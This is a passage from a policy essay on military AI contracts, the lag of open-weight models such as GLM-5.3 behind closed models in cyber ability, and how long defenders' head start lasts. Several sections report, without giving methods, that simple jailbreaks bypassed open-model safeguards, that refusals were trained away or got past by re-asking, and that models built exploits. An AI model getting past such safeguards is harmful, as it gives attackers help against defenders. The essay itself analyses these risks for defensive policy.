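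Anthropic's only real sanction was to stop supplying the model, and the designations made that sanction harmful to Anthropic itself. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the contract. Under Lin's ruling, a company that refuses would lose only the contract, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can also lose its place in the systems that other contractors build for the Pentagon. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

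Anthropic kept its two exclusions under more pressure than any other developer has faced, and this is the best evidence that a company can keep to its terms even when it loses a great deal by doing so. But the exclusions applied only to Anthropic's own model. The Pentagon moved the work to models without them, so they no longer restrain anything the Pentagon does.

### Catastrophic uses

The two exclusions would have done little to prevent catastrophe even if everyone had respected them. Neither mentions nuclear weapons or pathogens, and Anthropic's terms expressly allowed offensive cyber operations. A staff officer could have asked Claude whether to use a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind of advice that Payne's simulated crises tested. Using the weapon would not have counted as autonomous warfare as long as a person gave the order. The ban on autonomous weapons is more relevant to preventing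 catastrophe than the ban on surveillance, because machines that fire without a person's approval could make a crisis escalate faster than leaders can control it. The surveillance ban protects civil liberties.

Contract terms on catastrophic uses might be easier to agree on. The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, so "any lawful use" already excludes them, and a clause repeating the ban would not restrict the Pentagon any further. Terms on nuclear weapons are harder to agree on, because using these weapons is not always unlawful and a president may want advice quickly. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would still allow a model to draft the options and recommend one.

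## What a line is worth when other models reach the same capability

The Pentagon got around Anthropic's two exclusions by switching to other suppliers. An attacker whom one company turns away can also use another model, so a restriction denies attackers only the capabilities that the best unrestricted model lacks. Open-weight models matter most because anyone can download them and run them unobserved. Any one company's restriction is less effective the sooner these models catch up with closed ones.

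### Measuring the lag

Most estimates of the lag rest on the same calculation. If an open model comes out on date $D$ with a score of $S$, and $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least $S$, then:

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this to an index of general ability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the strongest closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. The lag measures how old an open model's abilities are, and a short one can hide a large difference from the best closed model.

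Other groups have made similar comparisons with their own tests. Epoch AI tracks general ability in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured both general and cyber ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber ability. Lee and Barry (2026) did the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

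| Who measured it | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Perhaps some open developers tune their models to well-known tests, or the public questions appeared in the training data.

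In cyber, how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months, so open models seem to be catching up.

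GLM-5.3 is the more important case, because Anthropic thinks it has reached the level that led the company to restrict Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks even once, though this was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). GLM-5.3 is probably close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but further behind at sustaining a long attack.

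None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. One hint comes from 2025, when the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI's researchers trained for biology did about as well on outside tests as o3, a closed model less than four months older. But OpenAI built both models, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a rival would catch up.

### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

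Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use the model (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can guarantee the first two only on its own servers. A downloaded copy keeps the third, but anyone with the weights can usually train refusals away.

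Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence allows almost any use, so GLM-5.3 doesn't even have the written ban on military use that the Chinese researchers ignored in Llama's licence.

In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has argued for restricting such models, so it had an interest in this result. But government testers got similar results with other open models. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a few of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

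Governments have done little to close this gap, even though open models are the easiest to misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open ones.

### Copying a closed model

Distillation can shorten the lag, and guarding the weights does nothing to prevent it, because a copier needs only the closed model's answers.

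A distilled model can learn only from the original's answers. If Fable refuses to write exploits, its answers contain none, so the classifiers that stop attackers also keep copiers from learning that skill. But Fable's answers do show how it writes code and works through long tasks, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability mostly to those general skills. A rival could copy them and then train its own model on cyber tasks. Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, but we can't tell from test scores whether it also used distillation.

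Anthropic uses its classifiers, fallback and stored records against copiers as well as attackers, but copying is harder to detect than an attack. A single request to explain a sorting program is harmless, and only the volume and pattern of many such requests reveal copying. Copiers can hide these signs by spreading the requests over thousands of fake accounts, as Anthropic says they often do.

Better defences against distillation would probably delay rivals without preventing them from catching up. Rivals can train on public text and code, hire experienced researchers and build their own practice environments. They also know from Mythos Preview that the capability is achievable.

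### What attackers use

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let a model carry out an attack step by step. Security testers originally built them for their own work. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to easy access to the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a hosted model, and an illegal reseller sells access to a connection that belongs to someone else.

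Both of these routes avoid the approval programmes for Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models, because no one screens an open model's users and a reseller's customer never has to pass an identity check. Price is another attraction. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)).

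The NCSC's statement is also evidence against the worst fears. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost less, but they were also noisy and easy to detect. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. So far, attackers seem to be benefiting more from cheap automation than from the rare skills that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict.

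On October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence, because a downloaded model sends no records to its developer and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. The rise that the NCSC reported also began within weeks of the release, but the agency didn't name GLM-5.3, and the new frameworks alone could explain the rise.

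### What the head start produced

Anthropic intended Project Glasswing to give defenders time before other developers released models similar to Mythos, possibly without safeguards. It never claimed that its restrictions on Mythos would permanently keep attackers from getting the same ability. AISI also describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time.

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in early April. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

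By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The June announcement doesn't give the number that had been patched. It identifies verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the patch. Judging how much safer Mythos Preview had made defenders would therefore require the number of flaws repaired, since the number found shows only how much work it created for them.

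Repairs appear to have sped up across the industry. NCSC head Richard Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credited AI in general, so it is unclear how much of this is due to Glasswing.

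The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. In June, it thought many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later.

### Comparing the delay with the repair time

A restriction gives defenders enough time if the months of delay are at least as many as the months they need to find, verify and repair their flaws and get the repairs installed. If $d$ is the delay and $r$ is the time they need, then:

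$$\text{months of exposure} = \max(0,\ r - d)$$

Suppose a company needs two months to find and fix a flaw, and its customers take four more to install the update. With no delay, attackers would have six months to exploit the flaw. A five-month delay would cut that to one, which is a large benefit even though the delay was too short to close the gap entirely. This measure is rough, since a skilled attacker can do a lot of damage in a month.

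Glasswing's first 50 partners had nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but the 150 that joined in June had less than three. Three months may be enough for a web browser, which updates itself. It is probably far too little for the power companies and hospitals in the June group, whose equipment may be difficult to take out of service.

Defenders outside the programme had no head start with Mythos. Z.ai argued that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those a few closed companies select. It reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). Open release helps these defenders, but it gives attackers the same tool on the same day, so $d$ is zero for everyone. A critic of open release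 told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Repairs also create a danger, because open-source projects often publish a fix before they release the update that contains it, and an attacker can work out the flaw by reading the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this with security fixes for Firefox. It produced working exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once. Fixing thousands of flaws therefore helps attackers against anyone slow to update. Projects can reduce the risk by shipping updates sooner after they publish the fixes.

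The comparison also has to be repeated for each stronger model. On December 1, the NCSC announced that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no planted flaws. It advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). If open models stay four to seven months behind, they could reach that level by mid-2027.

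Developers have less reason to keep a restriction once open models catch up. Weaker models could already reproduce what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable in June. In September, soon after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic began letting the public model search for software flaws. The timing may be a coincidence, but it fits Anthropic's policy of not blocking what other widely available models can do. A cyber restriction of this kind is better understood as providing a temporary lead than a lasting firebreak.

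### Why biology is different

A software company that learns of a flaw can often write a fix within days and send it to millions of computers. Protecting people against a new virus takes longer. Covid vaccines were developed faster than any before them, but the first approvals based on large trials still came about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most people waited longer for a dose. If open models also trail by four to seven months in biology, that delay is shorter than the time it took to get even these vaccines approved.

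A head start is also harder to use in biology than in cybersecurity. Defenders with Mythos can search their own code for the flaws an attacker would find, but a vaccine maker can't prepare for a pathogen that nobody has designed yet. The time is better spent on defences that work against many diseases, such as early detection, stocks of protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These take years to build, so a head start of a few months helps only if governments are already building them.

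Controls further along the path from an idea to a weapon may therefore be worth more than a longer delay. Someone who has designed a dangerous virus with a model's help still has to make it, and may have to order the DNA from a company. Many companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the design came from Claude, an open model or a textbook, so it loses little effectiveness when an open model reaches the same capability.

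DNA screening has weaknesses too. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies or make the DNA on a laboratory machine. Protein-design models may also produce a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list. Governments could make it harder to avoid screening or split an order by requiring every supplier to screen and to share information about suspicious orders. Catching unfamiliar harmful sequences requires software that predicts what a sequence does as well as checking what it resembles. Defenders could use restricted models to build this software before similar models are available to everyone.
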